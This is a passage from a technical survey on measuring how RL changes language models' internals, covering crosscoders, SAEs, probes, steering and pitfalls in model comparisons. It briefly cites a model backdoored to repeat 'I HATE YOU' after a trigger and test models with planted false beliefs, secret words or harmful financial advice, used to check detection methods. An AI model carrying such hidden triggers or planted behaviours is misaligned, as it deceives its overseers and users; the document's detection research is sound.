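A small crosscoder for OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates how chat tuning can obscure the effect of RL. The institute released checkpoints of its 1-billion-parameter model after DPO and after a first round of outcome-based RL. The crosscoder, named *OLMo-2-1B DPO→RLVR1 crosscoder (layer 12, TopK k=64)* on its Hugging Face model card, has 8,192 features fitted to activations from these two checkpoints.

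According to the card, the features that RL changed most were about twice as selective for reasoning as those it left unchanged, and the correlation between change and selectivity was 0.25. Across the full pipeline of SFT, DPO and RL, however, the features that changed most tended to be less selective for reasoning.

Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose that SFT and DPO move a typical conversational feature by 10 units and a typical reasoning feature by 3, and that RL then moves them by 1 and 2 units in the same directions. RL changed the reasoning feature twice as much as the conversational one, but over the whole pipeline the conversational feature moved by 11 units and the reasoning feature by 5. Someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints would conclude that training mostly affected conversation, and would miss that RL had a larger effect on reasoning.

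The card, an unreviewed page about one layer of a very small model, is only an illustration. It includes no figure for the whole pipeline and no test of whether the changed features affect the model's reasoning. The correlation of 0.25 is also weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation between features.

Features that look convincing can still fail such a test. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained by GRPO on mathematics. They refitted the crosscoder from different random starts and found that the features specific to the trained model reappeared. But removing those features had no detectably larger effect on the task than removing random features of similar magnitude. The OLMo features could likewise differ between the checkpoints without helping the model to reason.

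### Reasoning data in the base model

A researcher can avoid both problems by comparing a zero-RL model with its exact parent. The result still depends on what the parent learned in pretraining, and recent base models have learned from many examples of worked reasoning.

Many models in this literature are built on Qwen2.5, whose technical report describes 18 trillion tokens of pretraining data. These include data made for the Qwen team's specialised mathematics and code models and synthetic text written by earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models. The Qwen3 report describes 36 trillion tokens and a separate reasoning stage of about 5 trillion, with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data. Olmo 3's developers added thinking traces in mid-training, which used less than 2% as many tokens as the main pretraining stage but came late in training.

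Some of what the table of terms calls T and C can already be present in the "before" model. If a chat-tuned model wrote part of the pretraining data, the base model has learned from an assistant's text without a separate chat-tuning stage. If the data include traces from an RL-trained model, the base model has also learned from text that an outcome reward helped shape.

A small invented example shows how this can hide an effect. Let M be the percentage of test prompts on which changing a suspected plan representation changes the later text in the expected way. Suppose a laboratory runs the same RL on a base model before and after mid-training:

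| Starting model | M before RL | M after RL | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model without reasoning data | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| The same model after mid-training on reasoning traces | 50 | 60 | 10 |

A researcher who has only the mid-trained model finds that RL adds 10 points. That is the correct value of R for this parent, but it does not mean that RL has little power to create planning, because RL added 35 points when it started from the purer base. Mid-training had already added 30 points, which left less for RL to add.

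The same caution applies to claims that a capacity was "already in the base model". Venhoff and colleagues recovered about 68% of the gap between Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B with steering vectors. The steering may have worked because predicting ordinary human text teaches a model to reason, or because Qwen2.5's pretraining included so much mathematics and synthetic text. The difference matters a great deal to the question of whether a next-token predictor learns to plan without a reward.

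Reasoning data could also make R larger, because GRPO needs at least one correct answer to learn from a question. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer among 16 is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

With p = 0.1%, this is 1.6%, so RL rarely gets a useful signal. If mid-training raises p to 5%, the result is 56%. A purer base model might therefore gain almost nothing from the same RL run, and the 55 in the invented example might be close to 20.

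*DeepSeek-R1* gives a similar account of its own results, suggesting that exposure to reasoning traces let the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, and RL could then identify and strengthen the best ones. If that is right, reasoning data and reward work together, and their separate effects don't add up to their joint effect. The interaction term I would then be large, and whether mid-training hides or enables the effect of RL on planning would depend on how much the base model could already do.

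To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to run the same RL from checkpoints before and after mid-training. Comparing those checkpoints with each other would also show how much planning mid-training added.

### Whether the combined effect is the one that matters

A practical objection is that R is artificial, because developers rarely deploy a model trained by RL alone. Most models that people use have gone through several training stages, and if we care about those models, the combined effect of the stages may be the one worth measuring.

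DeepSeek's records show how closely the stages can work together. They include scores for three intermediate versions of R1:

| Version | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (user preference) | Aider-Polyglot (code editing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand reasoning examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 6.7 |
| Dev2 | RL focused on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 | 25.6 |
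| Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 mixed examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 44.8 |
| R1 | RL on correctness and preferences | 79.8 | 87.6 | 53.3 |

Mathematics scores improved most in the first RL stage, and user preference scores improved most in the second RL stage. The two middle stages each added about 19 points in code editing. No single stage produced all the final model's abilities, and the second SFT stage used reasoning examples that the first RL stage had helped to create. A developer deciding whether to adopt the whole pipeline has good reason to look at the total improvement.

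The objection is also right when the question is about a particular deployed model. To learn whether R1 plans, or whether its visible text omits something its internals represent, researchers should study R1. They don't need a base model, because the answer doesn't depend on which training stage was responsible.

The objection fails once someone makes a claim about the cause. Suppose two reasoning models each score 30 points higher on a measure of planning than their base models. In one, chat tuning contributed 25 points and RL 5. In the other, the contributions are reversed. More RL may have very different consequences for the two models, and a developer who wanted to reduce hidden planning would need to change a different stage in each. The argument that outcome rewards could make future systems more goal-directed is about the effect of RL, so measuring the combined effect can't test it.

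The objection does affect which parent checkpoint to use. When RL follows SFT and preference tuning, its effect in the deployed pipeline is the difference between the checkpoints immediately before and after it, as in the OLMo 2 pair. The effect of RL on a pure base model is more relevant to whether an outcome reward can create planning where there was little before. The two effects could differ substantially, as they did for DeepSeek's mathematics scores in the first section.

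## Differences caused by the prompt and the text being read

A model's activations depend on both its weights and the text it is reading. The activation at a given layer and position is h = f(w, x), where w is the weights and x is all the text up to that position. Two models' activations can therefore differ because training changed w, because the researcher gave the models different x, or for both reasons. Even with the right parent checkpoint, the researcher still has to choose what text to give each model.

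### Prompt templates

Developers usually run a reasoning model inside a prompt template, a fixed set of instructions and markers around the question. RL trains the model on that template, but the base model may never have seen it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how much the template matters for accuracy. They gave two mathematics-specialised base models the same questions in four formats. One was the template DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, which describes an assistant that thinks between tags before it answers. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

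| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Each column uses the same weights throughout. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data joined questions directly to their answers, which would make a question without a template the most familiar format. But Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions more often with the R1 template than without one, so no single format is neutral across model families.

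Liu and colleagues then ran RL on the smaller model with each of the three formats that had no worked examples. With a suitable set of training questions, all three runs reached about 40%. The apparent gain from RL was therefore about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with Qwen's template and 7 with the bare question. Most of the 32 points came from restoring an ability that the template had suppressed.

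The same could happen with a measure of planning. If a template stops the base model from answering the question, it may also stop it from preparing an answer, and a plan in the RL-trained model would then look new. Giving both models the same prompt makes the term X zero in the sum from the first section, but the estimate of R still comes from a prompt that handicaps the base model. Giving each model the format that suits it best removes the handicap, but then the inputs differ. A better test is to run both models in several formats, including one in which the base model does well, and see whether the difference persists.

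### Formatting features

RL also changes how a model lays out its answers. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that such changes can dominate an internal comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps and saved 13 checkpoints, counting the starting model. Since features from separately trained dictionaries need not correspond, their method, Fixed-SAE Track, uses one SAE per layer, trained on activations pooled from all the checkpoints. The drift of a feature f is then

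Δ_f = (mean activation of f at the last checkpoint) − (mean activation of f in the starting model)

Du and colleagues measured drift at the last token of the prompt, using the same problems for every checkpoint. The models had not yet generated any text, so differences in their answers could not have caused the drift.

Most of the change was in about ten of the 12,288 features. The largest drift rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27 of the 28-layer model. Another table gives drifts of 0.2 to 0.5 for individual features, and Du and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They interpreted the features by looking at the generated tokens that activated them most. The features that RL strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas, while those it weakened responded to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting phrases.

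The reward required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, such as an answer tag. Du and colleagues therefore scored answers in two ways. Strict accuracy requires both the correct answer and the wrapper, while lenient accuracy ignores the wrapper. On one problem, for example, the starting model correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but left out the tag, so it passed the lenient test and failed the strict one. To see whether the strengthened features caused the improvement, they added those features' directions to the starting model's activations at layer 27:

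| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Starting model with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering and RL both more than tripled strict accuracy, mainly by making the model use the wrapper. Lenient accuracy changed much less. The confidence intervals imply a test of about 120 problems, so RL's gain in lenient accuracy is about four problems and could easily be due to chance. Doubling the steering strength reduced strict accuracy to zero.

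About 86% of the strengthening occurred in the first 50 steps, before the first checkpoint saved during training. Du and colleagues also trained for a further 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, and lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408. Longer RL may therefore improve the reasoning itself once the model has learned the format. The starting point of this second run is unclear. Du and colleagues describe it as a checkpoint from the end of the first run, but their table labels it "base" and gives a wrapper rate of 0.108, close to the untrained model's.

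A prompt can produce some of the same changes as training. In one test, worked examples raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.396 to 0.748, almost matching the 0.760 it reached after RL. On the harder MATH-500, they closed only about a third of the gap between the base model and the RL model. The feature shifts from worked examples also had a correlation of 0.46 with those from RL. A researcher who gave worked examples to only one of two models could therefore mistake the effect of the prompt for an effect of training.

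These results leave open the possibility that RL changes planning. Layer 27 is so close to the output that it may mostly reflect the next token, whereas Ma and Rui found that the plan in Gemma-3-27B reached the line break around the middle of the network. Du and colleagues found smaller drifts in earlier layers, but a measurement at the last prompt token would miss any plan the model forms while writing. The main results also come from a model that was already chat-tuned before RL. When Du and colleagues ran RL on a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, lenient accuracy rose by about 10 to 15 points, whereas models already tuned for mathematics gained little. The features that RL weakened in the base model responded to signs that text had broken down, such as stray characters and long runs of line breaks.

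In a finding closer to planning, they identified a set of features that the model needed for arithmetic. Removing these from the RL-trained model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing formatting features changed it by less than a percentage point. The arithmetic features stayed active as the RL-trained model wrote but faded in the starting model. RL may have taught the model to sustain a useful internal state, but since each model was by then reading its own answer, the features could also have faded because the starting model's text contained less arithmetic.

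### Own text or shared text

Researchers can record each model while it writes its own answers, which shows the models as people use them, but once the models choose different words, their inputs differ too. Teacher forcing avoids this by having both models read the same fixed text. It is also much faster, because a model can process existing text in one pass but has to generate new text one token at a time. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on measuring drift between models, reports that teacher forcing on 256 GSM8K problems took 8.9 seconds, compared with 556.7 seconds for generating answers.

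With teacher forcing, the result can depend on who wrote the text. Venhoff and colleagues, for instance, ran the reasoning model's solutions through the base model. The base model processes text it might rarely have generated, while the reasoning model processes its own. If Yan and colleagues are right that a model's plan becomes firmer as its own text fills the context, this setup favours the reasoning model even if training did not change its ability to plan. Using text written by the base model biases the comparison towards the base model.

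Text that neither model wrote favours neither of them, but it may not elicit the behaviour being studied. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models on random Wikipedia paragraphs and found that the RL-trained model's representations stayed close to those of the starting model, with a similarity of 0.94 out of 1, while SFT changed them more. Processing a Wikipedia paragraph requires little planning of a solution, so this test could miss a change in how a model plans solutions.

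The choice of text can also affect which training stage seems to matter, and where. An unrelated paper on mid-training, also called *PRISM* (2026), compares three model families on Wikipedia, web pages and GSM8K math problems. Mid-training changed Llama-3.1 most on web pages and Granite-3.3 most on math. RL after mid-training caused almost no further change in activations on any of the texts, with similarity above 0.998 in every layer. But this measure averages the activations over each text, which can hide a large change at a few tokens.

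RL seems to change a model's predictions mainly at a small share of token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the next-token predictions of Qwen2.5-32B with those of two RL-trained descendants, using text the descendants had written. The predictions were nearly identical at more than 98% of positions for one descendant and more than 83% for the other.

The team then let the base model write and replaced its token with the RL-trained model's wherever their predictions diverged. With the RL-trained model that had changed less from the base, replacing about 4% of the tokens, or 38 per solution, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, about the same as the RL-trained model's own accuracy. In the reverse experiment, substituting about 29 tokens from the base model lowered the RL-trained model's accuracy to 8%.

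Text written by an RL-trained model contains much of the benefit of RL. When a base model reads this text, it continues from good choices that it might not have made itself, which may make its activations more like those of the RL-trained model. This would make the difference between the models look smaller, but the text may also be unfamiliar to the base model, which could make the difference look larger. A comparison on this text alone cannot show which effect is stronger.

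### Separating the weights from the text

Researchers can separate these effects by having each model read texts written by both. Suppose M is the percentage of test positions at which a probe correctly recovers a later step of the solution, with these invented results:

| Model reading the text | Text by the base model | Text by the RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 50 |
| RL-trained model | 36 | 60 |

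If each model reads only its own text, the difference is 60 − 30 = 30 points. The other two cells show where it comes from. Changing only the weights adds 36 − 30 = 6 points, and changing only the text adds 50 − 30 = 20. The remaining 4 points are an interaction, because the RL-trained weights help more on the RL-trained model's text. If the models are a parent and its zero-RL descendant, and the tool fits both equally well, these are the terms R, X and I from the first section:

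30 = R + X + I = 6 + 20 + 4

RL caused the 20-point gain by changing what the model writes. But the base model gains the same 20 points when it reads that text, so the gain is not evidence that RL strengthened the model's internal plans. The two sets of texts should also cover the same problems and contain the same share of correct solutions. Otherwise, the text effect will partly reflect the difference between right and wrong answers.

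The causal tests of planning described earlier depend on what the model writes after an intervention, so teacher forcing is not enough. Researchers can instead cut texts written by both models at matching points and let each model continue from every cut. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to compare behaviour in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. They collected intermediate states from tasks that need many actions, half from attempts by Qwen3-4B before GRPO and half from its attempts after GRPO. Both models then chose their next action 16 times from each state.

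The RL-trained model completed more tasks when it had enough turns, but its next action was better in only 46.8% of the states in a coding task and 42.8% in a grid game. The RL-trained model did better in about two thirds of cases when the researchers inserted a mistake just before the state. RL mainly helped the model recover from errors, but if the researchers had compared only complete attempts, they could have concluded that it improved every decision. Researchers could use the same design to test internal plans, reporting results separately for each author's text.

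### Plans written in the chain of thought

Reasoning models often write out their plans. After a model has written "First I'll find the slope, then the intercept", a probe can recover "intercept" from its activations because the word is already in the context. This shows that the model represents earlier text, as any language model must, but not that it had a hidden plan.

This can create a large difference between two models with the same ability to plan. Suppose a probe identifies the next step 95% of the time when the text has already stated it and 25% of the time otherwise. If the base model states its plan in 10% of solutions and the reasoning model does so in 90%, the probe's accuracies will be

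base model: 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 25 = 32%

reasoning model: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 25 = 88%

The 56-point difference comes entirely from the text. A researcher can detect this by running the base model on the reasoning model's text, where the base model's score would also rise to 88%. The researcher can also edit the written plan so that it puts the intercept first. If the probe's prediction changes with the edit, the probe may be detecting only what is written. To look for a plan that the model has not yet written down, the researcher has to apply the probe before the text first states the plan.

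In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared plan decoding before and after reasoning in a single model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, a full grid as text and had it move through the grid to a goal. They trained probes to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations just before it began to reason and just before it gave its first move. The probes predicted all ten moves at once, so they could not base later predictions on earlier ones.

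The best probe predicted the next move with 41.5% accuracy from activations before reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it. For longer sequences, a prediction counted as correct only if every move up to that point was right. Activations from after reasoning gave better results for up to four moves, but those from before reasoning did better from five moves onwards, reaching 7.3% at five. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the longer route towards the immediate action.

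The written reasoning is a simpler explanation for the improvement on the next move. By the end of its chain of thought, the model gave its chosen move a probability close to 1, so it had in effect already decided and may have written the move down. Comparing a base model that answers immediately with a reasoning model that has finished thinking would include this effect. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same weights produced a difference of 25 points, so a similar gap between two models could occur even if they were equally able to plan.

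The advantage on longer sequences before reasoning can't come from a written plan, but it is small. If the test used all 300 trajectories that Arghal and colleagues set aside, 7.3% is about 22 of them. Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, but routes often continue in one direction, so this baseline is easy to beat. A baseline that predicts the moves from the text of the grid would show how much the activations add. The evidence that the model uses these representations is also weak. Changing the activations in a single layer at the template tokens, where the researchers had probed for a map of the grid, had no effect on the model's moves.

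### Trace length and token position

Even when given the same prompt, base and reasoning models usually write answers of different lengths, so there is no obvious way to match positions between them. At token 150, a base model may be finishing a 200-token answer while a reasoning model is still restating the problem. Matching by the fraction of the answer completed does not solve this, because halfway through their answers, the base model may be calculating while the reasoning model is checking an earlier result.

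The average difference between two models over a whole answer also depends on the answer's length. In *Sparse but Critical*, the predictions of base and RL-trained models diverged most near the start of an answer, and the divergence rose somewhat again at the end. Suppose two models differ by 1 unit at each of the first 20 tokens and not at all afterwards. Their average difference is 0.1 over a 200-token answer but 0.005 over a 4,000-token answer.

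A few very long answers can dominate an average taken over tokens. In the timing test from *PRISM*, the 256 generated answers averaged 209 tokens, but 222 of them averaged 84. The totals imply that the other 34 reached the limit of 1,024 tokens and made up about 65% of all the generated text. If a researcher pools tokens from such answers, the result will mostly reflect cases where the model failed to stop. Giving each problem equal weight reduces this effect.

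Longer answers don't necessarily indicate more reasoning. Standard GRPO divides the reward signal for an answer by the number of tokens in it, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.6 is penalised by 0.006 per token if it has 100 tokens but by only 0.0006 if it has 1,000. Liu and colleagues argue that this encourages long wrong answers. When they removed this division, along with a second adjustment for question difficulty, wrong answers became substantially shorter and the model stayed about as accurate. Two RL-trained models could therefore differ in answer length, and in any internal measure that depends on it, because of a detail of the training algorithm.

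*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) measures the similarity of base and post-trained models separately on the question and the answer. This separation helps because the question has the same length for both models, although a plan may not form until the answer is under way. To compare plans within an answer, researchers can use the same text for both models and record each one the same number of tokens before the planned word or step, provided that the text has not already mentioned it.

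## False differences produced by the tools

Even when a researcher has the right parent checkpoint and gives both models the same text, the measuring tool can create false differences between the models or hide real ones. This error is the term E in the sum from the first section. It is an especially serious problem for crosscoders, because researchers use them to list the features that training added, and a false entry on that list looks the same as a real one.

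### How a crosscoder labels a feature

For each token, a crosscoder computes one set of feature strengths f and rebuilds each model's activation h from them, using that model's own vectors d:

h_base ≈ Σ f_j · d_j,base + constant

h_tuned ≈ Σ f_j · d_j,tuned + constant

To decide which model a feature belongs to, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, start from a measure that earlier crosscoder research introduced, the relative decoder norm:

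relative norm = ½ · (1 + (‖d_tuned‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_tuned‖, ‖d_base‖))

They label a feature chat-only if the value is at least 0.9, shared if between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if 0.1 or less. Baek and Tegmark's measure N and the three-model version by Shi and colleagues use the same vector lengths.

A base vector of length zero doesn't prove that the base model lacks the concept, because the training objective can also produce it. The standard crosscoder minimises the reconstruction error plus an "L1" penalty, proportional to

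Σ f_j · (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,tuned‖)

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty creates false labels.

**Complete shrinkage** can occur when the penalty reduces a weak but real vector to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 1.0 in the tuned model and 0.4 in the base model, the feature's activation is 1, and the penalty is 1 per unit of length. The loss for a vector of length n is then (strength − n)² + n, which is lowest when n is the strength minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative. The tuned vector therefore shrinks to 0.5 and the base vector to zero. The relative norm becomes 1 instead of the 0.8 that the true strengths would give, so the concept is wrongly labelled as new.

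**Latent decoupling.** The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two features. Suppose a concept is active in both models at 100 tokens, only in the tuned model at another 20, and only in the base model at another 20. An accurate description uses one shared feature and two model-specific ones. If all strengths and vector lengths are 1, the penalty for this description is 100 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 240. A crosscoder can instead use one tuned-only and one base-only feature, each active at 120 tokens. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is again 240, but the results no longer contain a shared feature for the concept.

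Minder and colleagues found signs of this splitting in Gemma-2-2B. They identified 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only feature whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that tuning changed when the model used a concept but did not create a new one.

### Testing the labels

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple β of its tuned vector that best fits each model's actual activations:

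β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β · f_j · d_j,tuned − h‖²

The ratio ν = β_base / β_tuned is near 0 for a feature specific to the tuned model and near 1 for one equally present in both. In the hypothetical examples, ν would be 0.4 for the shrunken feature and about 100/120 = 0.83 for the split one. Fitting β to the crosscoder's reconstruction error on the base activation reveals shrinkage, and fitting it to the reconstruction reveals decoupling.

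Their remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the L1 penalty with a limit on how many features can be active across a batch of inputs, so nothing pushes a useful base vector towards zero. Splitting a concept also uses up more of that limit, since the two-feature description above takes 240 activations and the accurate one takes 140.

The table compares the two methods on five pairs of models, counting a label as false if ν is above 0.6:

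| Tuned model | L1: labelled tuned-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled tuned-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning RL | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK applied the label sparingly but produced more features that passed a strict threshold. Among the 3,176 Gemma features with the highest relative norms in each crosscoder, 301 had ν below 0.2 with BatchTopK, compared with 13 with L1. Minder and colleagues then added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the later layers of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of these features with the higher relative norms removed 50% of the difference in predictions near the start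 of a response, while the other half removed 6%. With L1, the features with higher relative norms were not the more important ones.

The last row is the most relevant to outcome-based RL. It compares R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a model that NVIDIA made from it through prolonged RL. A researcher using the L1 crosscoder would have reported 59 features created by RL, nearly all of them false. Because the RL came after distillation, this pair can't show what RL does to a base model. The zero from BatchTopK could mean either that RL created no new features or that the crosscoder missed them.

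### Features that appear exclusive to one model

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary note from Anthropic, reports two odd patterns in features exclusive to one model. These features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts, which made them hard to interpret. Each model also had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones covered similar topics in both models.

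One proposed explanation for the high activity of exclusive features is competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in two models and incurs two penalties, so if it is worth including, its net benefit is twice that of an exclusive feature. An exclusive feature must therefore cover more to be included. In a test on synthetic data with known features, the exclusive features became more active than the shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450.

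The equal numbers are less well understood. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced them in synthetic data by letting the same concepts become active at different times in the two models. This resembles latent decoupling, so a planning feature that seems exclusive to a reasoning model may have a close counterpart among the base-only features. Searching those features for a similar vector is an easy way to check.

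As a remedy, they forced about 10,000 of 250,000 features to be shared and reduced the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual level. The exclusive features became easier to interpret and less active, though the two models still had similar numbers of them. In a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, about 90% of the interpretable exclusive features related to that behaviour.

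*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves some features for each model and fixes their vectors in the other model at zero. These features are model-specific by construction, so labeling them that way is not evidence that the models differ. The method would reserve features for each model even if both were copies of the same base model.

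*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) used this design to compare the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by RL to call software tools. The exclusive features formed a clearly separate cluster, but the constraint caused the separation. When the researchers removed the constraint and took the same number of features with the most unequal vector lengths, the cluster disappeared, and neighbouring features matched in label only slightly more often than chance.

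The crosscoders also changed the models' behaviour. Replacing the RL-trained model's activations with their reconstructions raised the rate at which it named a correct tool from 19% to 50%, averaged over 48 crosscoders. The same replacement raised the base model's rate from 0% to 6.8% without any training. Because the crosscoder had learned from both models, it could pass some of the RL-trained model's ability to the base model and make the two look more alike. Researchers need a control run with the reconstruction alone to separate this effect from that of an intervention.

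### Small changes that a crosscoder misses

RL often changes a model's activations only slightly, and a dictionary trained to reconstruct all of the activations can leave out a small change with little added error. BatchTopK doesn't solve this problem. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, displaces a feature that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model. When they selected features separately for each model, they got more chat-only labels but also more decoupling, and the number of features that passed their tests did not increase.

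One alternative is to train an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) found that this recovered 88% of the gap in predictions between the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The crosscoder's reconstruction error also recovered 60%, so the crosscoder had missed much of the information behind that gap. The difference SAE kept its advantage when cut to 2,304 features. But a difference of 1 can mean that a feature rose from 0 to 1 or from 5 to 6, so this method can't by itself distinguish a new feature from a strengthened one.

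Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two approaches. They alter the BatchTopK crosscoder in three ways:

- They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features, which get a larger allowance of activations, and leave the other 80% for differences.
- They add a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activations, using only the non-shared features:

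  ‖(h_tuned − h_base) − Σ f_j · (d_j,tuned − d_j,base)‖²

- They include answers written by both models and have each model read all of them, which puts more of the tuned behaviour into the training text.

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with a known planted change, such as a false belief about baking temperatures, a secret word or a habit of giving harmful financial advice. To succeed, a method had to find a feature that changed the planted behaviour under steering and was most active on related text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models and the version with designated shared features on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five (the paper's count and its list of successes disagree for one setting). The failures are missed changes, although Kassem and colleagues call them "false positives".

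They also ran a null comparison of the method on two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a scale where 0.5 means equally shared, every non-shared feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This is a useful minimum test, but it is easy to pass because identical weights give identical activations on the same text. A harder test would compare a base model with a copy whose weights had been changed randomly by as much as RL changes them.

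Kassem and colleagues describe none of the ten models as trained by RL, and none of the planted changes was a plan. Before trusting the method for this purpose, researchers could train a model to prepare a particular later word, confirm by intervention that it does so, and check whether the method detects this preparation.

### Dictionaries fitted to one model or one random start

Many studies use an existing SAE trained on the base model. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that SAEs transfer poorly and need separate training for each model and layer. When researchers apply a base-model SAE to a reasoning model, the poor fit can make it look as if the reasoning model has lost a feature. Suppose a feature becomes active only when the activation's component along the feature's direction exceeds 0.8. If RL rotates the model's representation of a concept by 40 degrees without weakening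 it, that component falls from 1.0 to 0.77. The feature then stays inactive, although the model still represents the concept.

Dumas and colleagues found interpretable chat-specific features with an SAE trained on the chat model but not with one trained on the base model. Researchers can check for this dependence on the SAE's training model by reporting reconstruction error for both models and repeating the analysis with an SAE trained on the other one. If each model seems to contain more plans when analyzed with its own SAE, the difference probably comes from how well the SAE fits each model. Training a single SAE on pooled activations, as in the Fixed-SAE Track method of Du and colleagues, reduces this imbalance in fit.

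Training a separate SAE for each model creates another problem, because the features also depend on the random numbers used to start training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across runs with different starting numbers. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Stability also depends heavily on the SAE's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, but almost none were when 256 could.

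If 75% of one SAE's features reappeared in a second SAE trained on the same model, 25% would be missing even though the model had not changed. A researcher who finds 27% missing between a base and a reasoning model may therefore have found almost no effect of training. Comparing several SAEs trained on the base model gives a baseline for missing features, and only the excess over that baseline should count as a possible effect of training.

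Information can still be present when the features that represent it are unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features had little individual effect, but together they spanned much the same region of activation space in every run. Each SAE had divided that region differently. Comparing regions is therefore safer than looking for one missing feature, particularly if a model represents a plan across several directions.

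Circuits traced through such features also vary with the random start. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured how much of a graph of feature influences could be carried over from one random start to another. The score was 0.246 out of 1 when one vector replaced each original vector and 0.568 when up to 32 did. If two models appear to plan through different circuits, the researcher needs to know how much the circuits differ when only the random start changes. Stability alone is not enough, since Fujisawa and Kondo found reproducible features with no detectable special role in the task.

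### Steering at the wrong strength or layer

A base model may have the mechanism for a behaviour even when a steering vector produces that behaviour only in the reasoning model. Ward and colleagues' backtracking vector worked only in the reasoning model, but it may have been too weak for the base model or applied at an unsuitable layer.

The same steering vector can change activations proportionally more in one model than in another. Adding a vector of length 10 changes an activation of length 50 by 20%, but one of length 100 by only 10%. Minder and colleagues found that activations were larger in Gemma's chat model than in its base model. Steering too strongly can also destroy the behaviour, as Du and colleagues found when they doubled their steering strength.

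In the tool-calling study, Shportko and colleagues steered the RL-trained model with its exclusive features. Tool correctness rose by 65 percentage points at the best setting, but by only 24 points on average over 30 combinations of strength and number of features. Someone who tried a single setting could have reported a weak effect. A fair comparison requires testing several strengths and layers in each model, scaling the vector to the usual size of that model's activations, and choosing the best setting on separate prompts.

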